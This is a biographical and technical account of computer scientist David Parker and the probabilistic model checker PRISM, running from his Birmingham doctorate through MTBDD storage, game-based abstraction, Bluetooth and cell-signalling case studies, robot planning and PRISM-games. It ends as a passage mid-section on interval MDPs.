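# David Parker: from a Birmingham doctorate on PRISM to an Oxford professorship

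## The Birmingham doctorate and the first version of PRISM, 1998 to 2002

David Parker is a computer scientist, a professor at Oxford and a tutorial fellow at its Trinity College, according to the university's *David Parker* page. He leads the development of PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a modelled system is to behave as required. He writes on his own page, *David Parker*, that he first built PRISM for his doctorate.

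PRISM belongs to a branch of computer science called formal verification. In model checking, a technique in this field, an engineer writes a model containing every state a system can be in and every step between states, together with a precise requirement, such as "two processes never enter the same critical section at once". A program then searches the whole model and reports whether the requirement holds. Testing, the more usual method, covers only a representative set of scenarios and misses problems in those nobody thought to try. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, proposed model checking in the early 1980s. By 2002, industry was using model checkers such as SMV and SPIN.

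Many systems involve chance. Some protocols toss electronic coins to break ties, components fail at random, and network traffic is predictable only statistically. If a link sometimes loses messages, it is more useful to ask how often messages arrive than whether they all do. Probabilistic model checking answers questions like this by automatically calculating whether a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour meets a precisely stated requirement. Parker's thesis, *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems* (2002), is about how to do this calculation for models with millions or billions of states.

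### A message and two ways to send it

In an invented example, a device has to send a message over an unreliable link. Each attempt with its fast method delivers the message with probability 0.90 and loses it for good with probability 0.02. With the remaining probability of 0.08, nothing happens and the device tries again. This is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states here are "waiting", "delivered" and "lost", and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1.

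Let x be the probability that the message eventually arrives. The first attempt delivers it with probability 0.90, and with probability 0.08 the device returns to its starting state, where the chance of delivery is again x. So x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The fast method therefore does not meet a requirement of delivery with probability at least 0.98.

The slow method delivers the message with probability 0.70, loses it with probability 0.01 and retries with probability 0.29. By the same reasoning, the probability of eventual delivery is 0.70/0.71, about 0.986, so the slow method passes. It needs more attempts on average, but with unlimited retries the result depends only on the ratio of deliveries to losses, and 70 to 1 is higher than 45 to 1. A large model works the same way, with one unknown and one equation for each state.

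If the device can pick a method before every attempt, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the device chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. The probability of delivery depends on the policy, so a model checker computes the highest and lowest values that any policy can produce. Here the highest is 0.986, from always using the slow method, and the lowest is 0.978, from always using the fast one.

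In his thesis, Parker calls a policy an "adversary", which suits how he used MDPs at the time. He typically modelled several processes running in parallel, with the policy choosing which one moves next in each state. The designer of a protocol doesn't control that choice and wants a guarantee that holds in the worst case. But a scheduler that never lets some process run will defeat almost any protocol, so Parker often restricts the calculation to fair policies, which don't ignore an available choice for ever. In one four-state MDP in the thesis, the minimum probability is 0 over all policies and 0.6 over the fair ones.

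A temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements about what happens over time. In PCTL, the logic that Parker used for Markov chains and MDPs, the message requirement is written P≥0.98 [ ◇ delivered ], where the diamond means "eventually". For an MDP, the formula holds only if every policy reaches the bound. The device with two methods therefore fails the requirement even though a better policy exists, because always choosing the fast method gives a delivery probability of only 0.978.

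PCTL can also express deadlines, and deadlines change the answer. Allow the device three attempts and work backwards:

- With one attempt left, the fast method is better, 0.90 against 0.70.
- With two left it is still better, at 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972.
- With three left the slow method gives 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.972 = 0.982, and the fast one 0.978.

So the best policy starts with the slow method and then switches to the fast one. This just meets the requirement, which neither method alone can do within three attempts. Without the deadline, the same update continues, and the values 0.985, 0.9856, 0.9858 approach 0.986. Parker's program solves MDPs this way, repeating the update until the values almost stop changing.

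Listing states one by one is hopeless for a real system, so PRISM has a small language of its own, based on an existing formalism called Reactive Modules. In it the device takes a few lines:

```
module sender
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 waiting, 1 delivered, 2 lost
  [] (s=0) -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=2) + 0.08:(s'=0);
  [] (s=0) -> 0.70:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2) + 0.29:(s'=0);
  [] (s>0) -> 1:(s'=s);
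endmodule
```

Each command has a condition on the left and the possible changes, with their probabilities, on the right. Two commands apply when s is 0, which gives the choice between fast and slow.

Parker warns on the first page of his introduction that verification results are only as dependable as the model is accurate. In the message example, a small error in the model changes the result. If the slow method really loses 2 messages in 100 attempts instead of 1, the delivery probability drops to 0.70/0.72, about 0.972, and a method that had passed now fails, even though the arithmetic was right both times.

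### Four years of building a tool

Marta Kwiatkowska supervised Parker's doctorate at the University of Birmingham. In his acknowledgements Parker also thanks Gethin Norman for "tireless help and advice", and names his funders as QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and the MathFIT programme of Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. In *PRISM*, a talk on the tool's history, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) date the start of development to 1998 and the first official public release to 2001. The thesis is dated 2002 and PRISM's website lists it as Parker (2002), but the university's repository lists the same work as Parker (2003).

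Parker writes that researchers had known suitable algorithms since the 1980s but had built few tools that implemented them, and he gives this as one of his main reasons for the project. He knew of two earlier prototypes, the Timing and Probability Workbench and ProbVerus, both of which dealt with Markov chains. He knew of no full tool for MDPs besides his own.

The doctoral work was collaborative, and the thesis is unusually exact about who did what. Parker alone developed the PRISM program and the hybrid method described below. Norman did most of the modelling for the case studies. Parker, Kwiatkowska and Norman worked together on translating the PRISM language into the program's internal data structure. An early version of this translation appeared in a 2000 paper with Luca de Alfaro and Roberto Segala at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. That paper gave a method for checking MDPs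 with compressed data structures, and Parker wrote the implementation used in its experiments. *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2002), presented at the same conference, introduced the tool and the hybrid method.

### Storing a matrix as a graph

The main obstacle for any model checker is state space explosion, the tendency of the number of states to grow exponentially with the size of the modelled system. One of the thesis's test cases is a polling system, in which a single server visits a ring of stations and serves any that have work waiting. The model has 240 states with 5 stations and 3,342,336 with 17.

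The program has to store the transition matrix, a table with a row and a column for every state. Each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state. Nearly all the entries are zero, so programs usually use a sparse matrix, which stores only the non-zero entries and their positions. This is fast, but it still needs space for every transition, and a model with a billion transitions won't fit on a workstation.

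Parker's alternative was the multi-terminal binary decision diagram, or MTBDD, a compact graph that stores a large table of numbers by sharing its repeated parts. Write the number of each state in binary. The bits of the row and the bits of the column together pick out one entry of the matrix, so one can find any entry by answering a yes-or-no question for each bit, walking down a tree of questions to a leaf that holds the number. The complete tree saves nothing. The saving comes from merging: wherever two parts of the tree are identical, the program keeps one copy and points both branches at it, and wherever the answer to a question makes no difference, it removes the question. (An ordinary binary decision diagram, which non-probabilistic model checkers were already using with great success, has only 0 and 1 at its leaves.)

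How much this saves depends heavily on the order of the questions. Consider the matrix for 2ⁿ states with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. If the questions alternate between row bits and column bits, starting with the first of each, the graph only has to record after each pair whether the bits have matched so far, and its size grows in proportion to n. If all the row bits come before any column bit, the graph needs a separate branch for every possible row, so its size grows like 2ⁿ. In one step of a real system most variables keep their old values, so a transition matrix resembles this diagonal one in much of its structure.

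How the states are numbered matters just as much. The polling system with 15 stations has 737,280 states. Numbering them in sequence produced a graph with 594,309 nodes, while giving each variable in the PRISM description its own group of bits produced a graph with 1,942 nodes.

When both choices are made well, an MTBDD can be much smaller than a sparse matrix. Another test case models a factory in which Kanban tickets control the flow of jobs between four machines. It is a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates instead of probabilities for its steps so that it also covers how long things take. With up to eight jobs at each machine, the model has about 134 million states and 1.5 billion transitions. A sparse matrix would need about 18 gigabytes to store it, while the MTBDD took 287 kilobytes.

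### Where the compression fails

Whether an event has probability exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends only on which steps are possible, so PRISM can check this by searching the graph of states, without arithmetic. Parker checked a requirement of this kind for Michael Rabin's randomised mutual exclusion algorithm with ten processes. The model had 4.7 × 10¹³ states, and the check took 12.8 seconds on a machine with 512 megabytes of memory.

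A bound like 0.98 is harder to check because the program must solve the equations, one per state, by iteration. It keeps its current estimates for all the states in a list, the solution vector, and repeatedly multiplies the matrix by this vector to get better estimates. In the pure MTBDD version, Parker stored the vector as a graph too.

For some models this worked very well. The largest was a shared coin protocol, part of a method by James Aspnes and Maurice Herlihy for getting processes to agree on a value. With ten processes it has 7,598,460,928 states ("more than 7.5 billion" in the thesis's abstract). The MTBDD calculation fitted comfortably into 512 megabytes, where a sparse matrix would have needed 1,300 gigabytes. Parker reports 63,241 iterations averaging 9.79 seconds each, or about a week in total.

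He also acknowledges that such results "are not typical". More often, the sparse matrix performed much better. On the Kanban model with up to three jobs per machine, which has only 58,400 states, an iteration took 45.5 seconds with MTBDDs and 0.05 seconds with a sparse matrix. The MTBDD version ran out of memory on models with as few as 70,000 states, while the sparse version could handle a few million.

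Parker traced the trouble to the vector. The matrix never changes during the calculation, but the vector changes at every iteration and tends to lose any regularity it started with. An MTBDD is small only if it can share parts, and it can share little when nearly every number is different. In the Kanban model with two jobs per machine, the vector soon held 4,600 distinct values, one for each state, which is the worst possible case. The vector for one model of FireWire (a standard for connecting electronic devices) never held more than five distinct values, though the model had more than 200,000 states. Parker's explanation is that randomised protocols of this sort make a few simple random choices, such as coin tosses, so the same numbers keep recurring.

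He tried rounding the vector at each step so that nearly equal values would merge. This did not shrink the graphs much, and in several cases the calculation either never converged or converged to a wrong answer. Reordering the questions, a common technique in non-probabilistic model checking, did not help either, because it leaves the number of distinct values unchanged.

### The hybrid method

Parker's hybrid method stores the matrix as an MTBDD because the matrix compresses well. The vector doesn't compress well, so the method stores it in an array with one entry per state, which stays the same size however irregular the values become.

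The two are difficult to combine. To multiply, the program follows every path of the graph that ends in a non-zero number, and each path yields one matrix entry. The entries come out in a jumbled order, which is harmless because each one only adds to a running total. But the compact binary numbering covers many states that the system can never reach, and an array with slots for all of them could be enormous. Parker therefore attached a number, called an offset, to each node of the graph. Adding up the offsets along a path gives the entry's position, counting only reachable states.

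This first version was far faster than MTBDDs alone, but on the larger Kanban models it was still about ten times slower than a sparse matrix, because the program walked through the same shared parts of the graph again and again. So Parker replaced the lower parts of the graph with small ready-made sparse matrices, within a limit of about one megabyte. The speed then came close to that of the conventional method. For the Kanban system, Parker gives these figures for the improved version:

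| Jobs per machine | States | Seconds per iteration: MTBDD only | Sparse matrix | Hybrid | Total memory: sparse matrix | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58,400 | 45.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7 MB | 2 MB |
| 4 | 454,475 | out of memory | 0.41 | 0.53 | 59 MB | 12 MB |
| 5 | 2,546,432 | out of memory | 2.70 | 3.19 | 356 MB | 60 MB |
| 6 | 11,261,376 | out of memory | out of memory | 16.1 | – | 265 MB |

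The computation in the last row took 891 iterations, or about four hours. It used 265 megabytes of memory. The matrix, for a model with 11 million states, took up less than one megabyte, and the arrays took up the rest.

Parker sums up the gain as "approximately an order of magnitude" in the size of model that a workstation can handle, which is somewhat generous. With 512 megabytes, the largest model he solved had 11 million states, against 2.5 million for sparse matrices. On a shared machine with 1 gigabyte, the figures were 41 million and 7 million. Dividing memory by states in the Kanban case gives about 143 bytes per state for the sparse matrix and 24 for the hybrid, a factor of six. That is still a large gain for almost no loss of speed. But once the matrix takes up almost no memory, the arrays limit the size of the model, and compressing the matrix further can't help. Parker reached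 the same conclusion and argued that future work should concentrate on abstraction, which means analysing a smaller model in place of the large one.

The hybrid method also did poorly on MDPs. It had to treat the MDP as several matrices, one for each choice, and did unnecessary work on states with fewer choices than the maximum. On the coin protocol with six processes (4.6 million states), an iteration took 6.21 seconds, against 3.37 with a sparse matrix and 1.83 with MTBDDs alone. No single method was best in every case, and PRISM shipped with all three as "engines" the user could choose between.

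By the time Parker finished the thesis, more than 350 people had downloaded the program, and some had applied it to anonymity protocols and power management. He listed many features it still lacked. Notably, for an MDP, PRISM computed the highest or lowest probability but not the policy that achieves it. In the message example, it would have returned 0.986, and the user would have had to work out that the slow method was the one to use. In 2002 Parker listed producing the policy as future work, saying it would be "useful feedback to the user".

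## Research posts at Birmingham and Oxford, 2002 to 2012

Parker stayed at Birmingham for about five years after his doctorate and then spent about five at Oxford. His job titles for this decade are hard to establish. The University of Oxford's biography lists only his two professorships, and he was still "Dr. Dave Parker" on his lecture slides in 2011.

On his University of Oxford page, Parker lists himself as "named researcher" on three consecutive projects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the first, on verifying probabilistic protocols (2003 to 2006), and the third, on verifying software (2007 to 2010). Microsoft Research funded the second, on signalling inside cells (2006 to 2007). In British grants, a named researcher is usually someone whose salary the grant pays while a senior colleague leads the project, so these were probably fixed-term research posts.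 In 2010 he became a co-investigator, sharing responsibility for PRISMATIC, a project that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded until 2011. He was also an associate member of VERIWARE, a European Research Council project that began in 2010.

Parker's papers up to 2006 list Birmingham's School of Computer Science as his address. In July 2007 the PRISM website announced that the team had moved to Oxford, where Kwiatkowska had taken a post. Oxford's computer science department was then called the Computing Laboratory. In 2010 he and Kwiatkowska taught a five-part course at a summer school in Copenhagen, and in the autumn of 2011 he lectured to Oxford students. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2011) used the Kanban factory from his thesis to explain how PRISM stores large models. According to Parker's *Teaching*, his first Birmingham course was in 2012.

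### Three names in alphabetical order

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker published their first joint papers in 2000. Parker notes in *Publications* that most author lists are alphabetical, so his usual place at the end does not indicate who did the work. His list has 73 entries for 2003 to 2012, 48 of which include all three names.

In his thesis, Parker set out who had done what. The later papers are less clear about this, but one small clue is the signature "mxd/gxn/dxp" in the first lines of the code for a model from a 2004 study of Bluetooth. The last two were Norman's and Parker's usernames at Birmingham, and the first is presumably that of Marie Duflot, the study's first author. Parker was apparently writing models by then as well as the program that checks them.

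Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2016) described their method as "theory-to-practice (and practice-to-theory)" in *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, a talk about the tool's past and future. In a 2024 talk, Kwiatkowska and colleagues called it "challenge-driven tool development". When they can't use PRISM to answer a question about a system, they work out the mathematics, add it to the tool, and then use the new version on harder systems.

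PRISM's support for costs is a plausible example of a feature prompted by the group's own studies. The group had been studying power management since 2002, and in its Bluetooth paper of November 2004 it analysed how long something takes. Both studies needed a model that adds up time or energy as it runs. Development versions of PRISM with this feature came out in January 2005. The dates fit, but they don't prove which study prompted the change.

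Some case studies also corrected earlier work. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues said in the 2016 talk that PRISM had exposed flaws in an existing analysis of NAND multiplexing, a way of building reliable circuits from unreliable components by duplicating them.

### How long two Bluetooth devices take to find each other

Bluetooth devices hop rapidly between 79 radio frequencies to avoid interference. Before two devices can exchange data, one has to find the other using an agreed set of 32 frequencies. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (2006), Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues calculated how long this search can take.

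The searching device, or sender, works in slots of 312.5 microseconds. It transmits on two frequencies in two slots, listens for a reply on the same two in the next two slots, and then moves on to the next pair. In 10 milliseconds it covers 16 frequencies, called a train. It repeats the train for 2.56 seconds and then switches to the other train. One frequency changes trains every 1.28 seconds.

The receiver listens on one frequency for 11.25 milliseconds, long enough for a whole train to pass, and then sleeps for the rest of a 0.64-second cycle. If its frequency isn't in the current train, it hears nothing and goes back to sleep. If it hears the sender, it waits two slots, replies, and pauses for a random even number of slots from 0 to 254. If two receivers reply at the same moment, their replies collide, and the random pause makes another collision unlikely.

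Each device has a 28-bit clock that determines its frequencies, and nobody can know the values of the two clocks when the search begins. Duflot and colleagues therefore had to allow for 17,179,869,184 starting configurations. They built a Markov chain in which each step is one tick of the clock, though in the code on the website, a whole cycle in which the receiver receives nothing is a single large step. At first the model was too big to check, according to a 2006 tutorial on the PRISM website, so they fixed the receiver's starting frequency and checked 32 chains separately, each with 536,870,912 starting states. The MTBDDs from Parker's thesis made it possible to store them.

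The tutorial gives the question in PRISM's notation:

```
R=? [ F replies=K {"init"}{max} ]
```

R stands for an expected cost, here the time that passes. F means "eventually", so the program adds up time until the sender has heard K replies. The last part takes the highest result over all the starting states. PRISM's *Bluetooth Device Discovery* gives these results:

| Replies | States per chain, on average | MTBDD nodes, on average | Shortest expected time | Longest expected time |
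|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,440,187,794 | 13,713 | 2 slots (0.6 ms) | 8,229 slots (2.57 s) |
| 2 | 56,341,202,369 | 1,807,868 | 146 slots (46 ms) | 16,565 slots (5.18 s) |

The worst case for one reply, 8,229 slots, is four cycles of listening and sleeping, each 2,048 slots long, plus 37 slots. The receiver wakes, hears nothing and goes back to sleep four times before it hears the sender. The random pause comes only after the first reply, so the time to that reply is fixed for a given start, and the "expected" time is just that time. With two replies, the expected time includes the pause, which averages 127 slots. That is most of the best-case time but a tiny fraction of the worst.

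In the 2016 talk, Kwiatkowska and colleagues summed up the study as 32 chains with over 3 × 10¹⁰ states each and a worst-case expected discovery time of "at most 5.17s". Those figures fit the version with two replies, although 16,565 slots is 5.177 seconds, slightly more than the talk's figure. If one reply is enough, the limit is 2.57 seconds.

Testing could not have established either limit. At one trial per second, working through every starting configuration would take about 540 years. A tester or a simulation has to sample instead, which requires assuming how likely each starting configuration is. The resulting average depends on that assumption, and Duflot and colleagues give an example in which a seemingly harmless assumption leads to a wrong estimate. Even a tester who hit the worst case could not know that nothing worse existed. The exhaustive calculation finds the worst case with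 certainty and identifies the starting configurations that produce it.

The guarantee still applies only to the model, which has one receiver, so the collisions that the random pause is meant to prevent never occur. The model also assumes that the sender is already transmitting when the receiver first listens and that the clocks don't drift. The Bluetooth standard allows some choice in the length of the receiver's cycle, and Duflot and colleagues chose 0.64 seconds. Since the worst case is mostly four cycles of waiting, a different length could change it considerably.

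### Merging states and adding a player

The Bluetooth chains were enormous but regular, so they compressed well. Many models don't, and Parker's thesis had recommended abstraction for those. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker published an abstraction method in 2006 in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*. The paper won the best paper award at QEST, a conference on the quantitative evaluation of systems.

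The message device from the previous section can illustrate the idea. Suppose now that its link is either clear or noisy, and stays that way. The last column gives the chance of eventual delivery if the device always uses the same method:

| Link | Method | Delivered | Lost | Retry | Eventual delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Fast | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.978 |
| Clear | Slow | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.986 |
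| Noisy | Fast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.889 |
| Noisy | Slow | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.968 |

Merging "waiting on a clear link" and "waiting on a noisy link" into a single state shrinks the model, but the smaller model no longer records which link the device has. What can we still learn from it about the best delivery probability the device can achieve?

A crude answer is to treat the missing fact as one more choice in the MDP. The merged state then has four options, and the possible results run from 0.889 to 0.986. This range is correct but needlessly wide, because the bottom figure comes from a device that uses the fast method on a noisy link, which the best policy would never do.

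The 2006 method gives the two kinds of choice to separate players. The first player decides which of the merged states the system is in, and the second then picks the action. This makes the model a stochastic game, in which several players choose actions and chance also affects the outcome. The second player always tries to get the message delivered, since the question is about the best policy. If the first player works against delivery, it picks the noisy link, the second player responds with the slow method, and the probability of delivery is 0.968. If the first player helps, the probability is 0.986. The best achievable probability must lie between these two numbers, whichever link the device has.

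The small model is enough to decide whether some policy reaches 0.95. A target of 0.98 lies between the bounds, so the program has to split the merged state and try again. The three worked with Mark Kattenbelt to develop this into an automatic loop of abstracting, computing bounds and refining, which they published in full in 2010. The saving depends on merging states well, because a bad merge can give bounds of 0 and 1, and solving a game takes more work than solving an MDP of the same size.

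Merging two states saves little, but merging is useful for software, where a single 32-bit variable has more than four billion possible values. The research council's 2007–10 grant was for extending PRISM to extract models from software, and in 2009 the same four published a version of the method for C programs with random behaviour. The first player in all this work is only a way of calculating with missing information, whereas PRISM-games, a later extension of the tool, deals with systems that have real competitors.

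### PRISM 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0

PRISM 2.0 came out in March 2004 with an improved modelling language and a new graphical interface. Version 2.1 followed in September and ran on Windows as well as Linux and Solaris. These changes probably mattered as much as any new algorithm to people who weren't verification specialists.

PRISM 3.0, released in 2006, let users attach costs or rewards to states and steps, so they could calculate how long a protocol takes or how much power it uses, as well as how likely it is to succeed. For the original message device, with one unit of cost per attempt, the expected number of attempts is 1/0.92, or about 1.09, for the fast method and 1/0.71, or about 1.41, for the slow one. A designer can weigh these numbers against the delivery probabilities.

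The same version added a simulator. A user could step through a model to find mistakes in it, or have PRISM generate many random runs and estimate a probability from them. Sampling avoids building the whole model, so it can handle systems too large for the exact methods, but a precise estimate takes many runs. With 10,000 runs of the fast method, the standard error is about 0.0015, which is too large to distinguish the method's true value of 0.978 from the required 0.98 with any confidence.

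In 2009, PRISM version 3.3 added linear temporal logic, in which users can describe the order of events over a whole run, for example "visit A, then B, and never enter C".

PRISM 4.0 had an early release in December 2010, and the team presented it at a conference in July 2011. Its main addition was support for probabilistic timed automata, which are models with clocks that take any real value. In a small example from the 2016 talk by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a sender waits between 1 and 2 time units and then transmits, with a 0.9 chance of success. After a failure it waits between 3 and 5 units before trying again, and it gives up after a set number of tries. The Bluetooth model could count ticks because both devices work in fixed slots. In a probabilistic timed automaton, an event can happen at any moment within a range, so there are infinitely many states and no program can list them.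 Parker names game-based abstraction as one of PRISM's methods for these models. It merges the infinitely many clock values into finitely many groups and computes bounds.

With version 4.0 the team also released a suite of benchmark models on which other researchers could compare their tools. Downloads of PRISM had passed 10,000 by March 2008 and 25,000 by February 2012. Downloads are weak evidence of serious use, but in 2011 Shinji Kikuchi and Yasuhide Matsumoto of Fujitsu won a best paper award for applying PRISM to cloud computing.

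### Cells and DNA

A continuous-time Markov chain, the kind of model used for the Kanban factory, also suits chemical reactions inside a cell. Molecules collide at random, and averages can be misleading when only a few of each kind are present. Each state records which molecules are present and which have bound together, and each reaction has a rate.

A pair of molecules that binds at a rate of 3 per second and separates at a rate of 1 per second is bound 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the time in the long run. If the pair starts apart, the probability that it is bound after t seconds is 0.75 × (1 − e⁻⁴ᵗ), which is about 0.65 after half a second. A real pathway has many such reactions that affect one another, so the answer is harder to write down, and PRISM computes it from the model.

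John Heath, Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Oksana Tymchyshyn applied this to the FGF pathway, a chain of reactions through which a cell responds to the protein fibroblast growth factor. They published the study in 2006 and a longer version in 2008. In the 2016 talk, Kwiatkowska and colleagues gave it as an example of using PRISM to investigate conjectures. A biologist who suspects that one reaction controls a signal can change that reaction in the model and see whether the signal changes as predicted, though laboratory experiments are still needed to show whether real cells behave the same way. The journal *Theoretical Computer Science* gave the 2008 paper its award for the most cited article of 2005 to 2010.

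In 2012 Parker worked with Matthew Lakin, Luca Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Andrew Phillips on DNA computing, in which engineers design DNA strands that carry out a calculation by displacing one another in a set order. They used PRISM with DSD, a design tool for such devices, to check the correctness, reliability and speed of designs. The 2016 talk cites this study for finding design flaws.

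## Return to Birmingham: games, robots and learned policies, 2012 to 2022

Parker seems to have moved back to Birmingham in the autumn of 2012. He organised a workshop in Oxford that July, but by October, according to his University of Oxford page, he had a postdoctoral vacancy at Birmingham on HIERATIC, an EU-funded project. The project's members met in Birmingham that December.

The date he became a professor is less clear. An undated University of Birmingham staff profile, *Dave Parker*, lists him as "Dr Parker". His news page records papers, talks and students month by month but has no entry for a promotion.

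Parker taught courses ranging from an introduction to computer science to computer-aided verification, his own subject. He supervised or co-supervised about ten doctoral students in these years. Besides the EU, his funders included the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, for a project he led on the security of systems under attack, and DARPA, for work that included the software of an unmanned undersea vehicle. From October 2021 to 2023 he was a Turing Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, where he worked on the formal verification of AI systems.

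### From checking a system to choosing a policy

In his thesis, Parker mostly wanted guarantees that hold under every policy. After 2012 he increasingly treated the choices as the designer's to make. The designer wants to know whether at least one policy meets the requirement and, if so, which one. By this standard, the message device meets the requirement of 0.98 because it can always use the slow method.

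Producing a policy takes little extra arithmetic, because PRISM already compared the actions in every state to find the highest probability. It now also has to record which action was best. Ties need some care, since choosing the wrong one of two tied actions can produce a policy that puts off the goal forever. With three attempts allowed, the device now gets an instruction it can follow (slow first, then fast), whereas in 2002 the user got only the probability, 0.982.

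Gethin Norman, Parker and Jeremy Sproston published a scheduling example in 2013, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues included in their 2024 talk. Two processors share six small computing tasks, each of which takes a random amount of time. For example, a multiplication on the first processor takes 2, 3 or 4 time units with equal probability. A schedule designed for fixed task times finishes in 13.19 picoseconds on average. The best policy, which can adapt to how long earlier tasks took, averages 12.23 picoseconds, about 7% less, but saves almost no energy.

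They then added a third processor that is faster than the second but sometimes fails, so the task has to run again. With a failure probability of one half, the policy that uses the least energy is one a designer would be unlikely to write down unprompted. It gives the unreliable processor the first task and, if that succeeds, another one later. If the first task fails, the policy never uses that processor again.

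### A robot that checks offices

Parker's main partners in applying this to robots were Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, both at Birmingham until they moved to the Oxford Robotics Institute. By 2014, as Parker notes in his publication list, they had run their planner on a mobile service robot. The fullest account is by Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*. (Fatma Faruq was one of Parker's doctoral students.)

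The robot has a map with a node for each useful location. The probability of getting from one node to the next at a given time of day, and how long that takes, are estimated from its past trips. This makes the map an MDP. The user writes the task in a temporal logic, for example "check these six offices". In one test task, described on a conference poster, Lacerda and colleagues had the robot reach three numbered locations without first passing through a fourth.

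Earlier planners that minimised time usually assumed that some policy was certain to finish the task. In an office, somebody may have shut a door. Lacerda and colleagues therefore gave the planner three aims in strict order:

1. Maximise the probability of finishing the whole task.
2. Among the policies that tie on this, get as much of the task done as possible.
3. Among those that still tie, take the least time.

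The order matters. If the robot only minimised the time until it could do nothing more, a good policy might be to make the task impossible straight away. If progress came first, the robot might choose a policy that nearly always got close to finishing but could never finish.

To compute these values, the planner records in each state how much of the task is done. It removes the states after which no further progress is possible, so that it stops counting time there, and then updates the three values for each state together, using the second and third only to break ties. It can also split the expected time by outcome. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.8 after 10 minutes on average and otherwise gives up after 4. The overall average of 8.8 minutes describes neither case well, so the two separate times are more useful for scheduling the robot's next job.

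Lacerda and colleagues ran the system on a robot that did service tasks in an office for long periods. In an earlier paper from Birmingham, *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees*, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes looked for policies that guarantee a probability of finishing by a deadline while also trying to meet less important goals. The guarantees hold in a real corridor only if the probabilities from past trips are still accurate.

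### Adding other players

Parker and his colleagues first released PRISM-games, a tool for stochastic games, in 2013. The group had earlier used such games to shrink models, but in PRISM-games the players represent real parties with their own goals, such as an attacker and a defender. A user can ask what a group of players can guarantee whatever the others do. Version 2.0, released in December 2015, let users combine several requirements for one strategy.

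At first the players had to take turns. Version 3.0, released in January 2020, let them move at the same time, which can change the answer greatly. In an invented example, a sender has one attempt to deliver a message over either of two channels. Channel A delivers it with probability 0.9 and channel B with probability 0.6, but a jammer can block one of them completely.

- If the jammer sees the sender's choice first, it blocks that channel, and the probability of delivery is 0.
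- If the sender sees the jammer's choice first, the jammer's best move is to block A, and the sender gets 0.6 on B.
- If they choose at the same moment, the sender should pick at random, using A with probability 0.4. If the jammer blocks A, the message arrives with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and if it blocks B, with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

So the sender can guarantee 0.36, but only with a random policy, because the jammer can defeat any fixed choice.

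Version 3.0 added Nash equilibria for players whose goals, unlike those of the jammer and the sender, are not directly opposed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. For example, if two devices share a channel and lose both messages when they transmit together, it is an equilibrium for the first to transmit while the second waits, and the reverse is another. This is a weaker result than the guarantee against the jammer because it holds only if the other players keep to their strategies, and the two devices still have to agree on which equilibrium to use.

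The 2024 talk by Kwiatkowska and colleagues lists attack and defence in computer security among the applications. It also lists a protocol for distributing energy, whose flaws the researchers fixed by changing the incentives.

### The 2016 award, and the competition

In 2016 Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker won the HVC award, which the Haifa Verification Conference gives for the most influential work of the previous five years in formal verification, simulation and testing. The University of Oxford's *PRISM creators win the 2016 HVC Award* reports that the committee cited "the invention, development and maintenance" of PRISM. Maintenance is rarely rewarded in academic research, but the recognition seems apt for software that had by then been in development for more than 15 years. Users had downloaded it more than 50,000 times, and researchers had published almost 500 papers on its use and development.

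On his University of Oxford page, Parker calls PRISM "the most widely-used software tool for verification of probabilistic systems". This is plausible, since by January 2021 he had counted over 400 papers by outside teams that used or built on it, but he gives no comparable figures for the several other tools. The best known of these is probably Storm, from a group with roots at RWTH Aachen University. Its developers, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), write in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* that it "has long excelled in performance". Both claims could be true. A newcomer might choose PRISM for its graphical interface and self-contained installation, while a researcher who has a huge model or works in Python has good reasons to choose Storm. Volk and colleagues also name PRISM's modelling language as one of the standard ways to describe a model, so Parker's influence probably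 extends beyond the people who run his program.

The developers have compared their tools in an event called QComp. The 2019 and 2020 editions each covered PRISM and eight other tools. Parker and Tim Quatmann, one of the developers of the rival tool Storm, were among the co-authors of both reports. Neither is neutral, since each works on a competing tool, but they can at least check each other.

PRISM usually stops computing once its estimates barely change, which can produce wrong answers. For example, a device that delivers its message with probability 0.0000001 per attempt, and otherwise tries again, is certain to succeed eventually. But the first update moves the estimate only from 0 to 0.0000001, so a program that stops at changes below one millionth would report a probability of about 0 instead of 1.

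In 2017 Christel Baier, Joachim Klein, Linda Leuschner, Parker and Sascha Wunderlich added a remedy called interval iteration to PRISM. The program runs a second series of estimates that starts above the true value, and it stops only when the two series are close together. For the fast method in the message example, the lower series runs 0.900, 0.972, 0.97776 and the upper one 0.980, 0.9784, 0.97827. The true value, 0.97826, always lies between them.

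### When the probabilities are uncertain

Interval iteration makes the arithmetic reliable but does not correct wrong numbers in the model. In an interval MDP, which is unrelated to interval iteration, the modeller gives a range for each probability instead of a single number.

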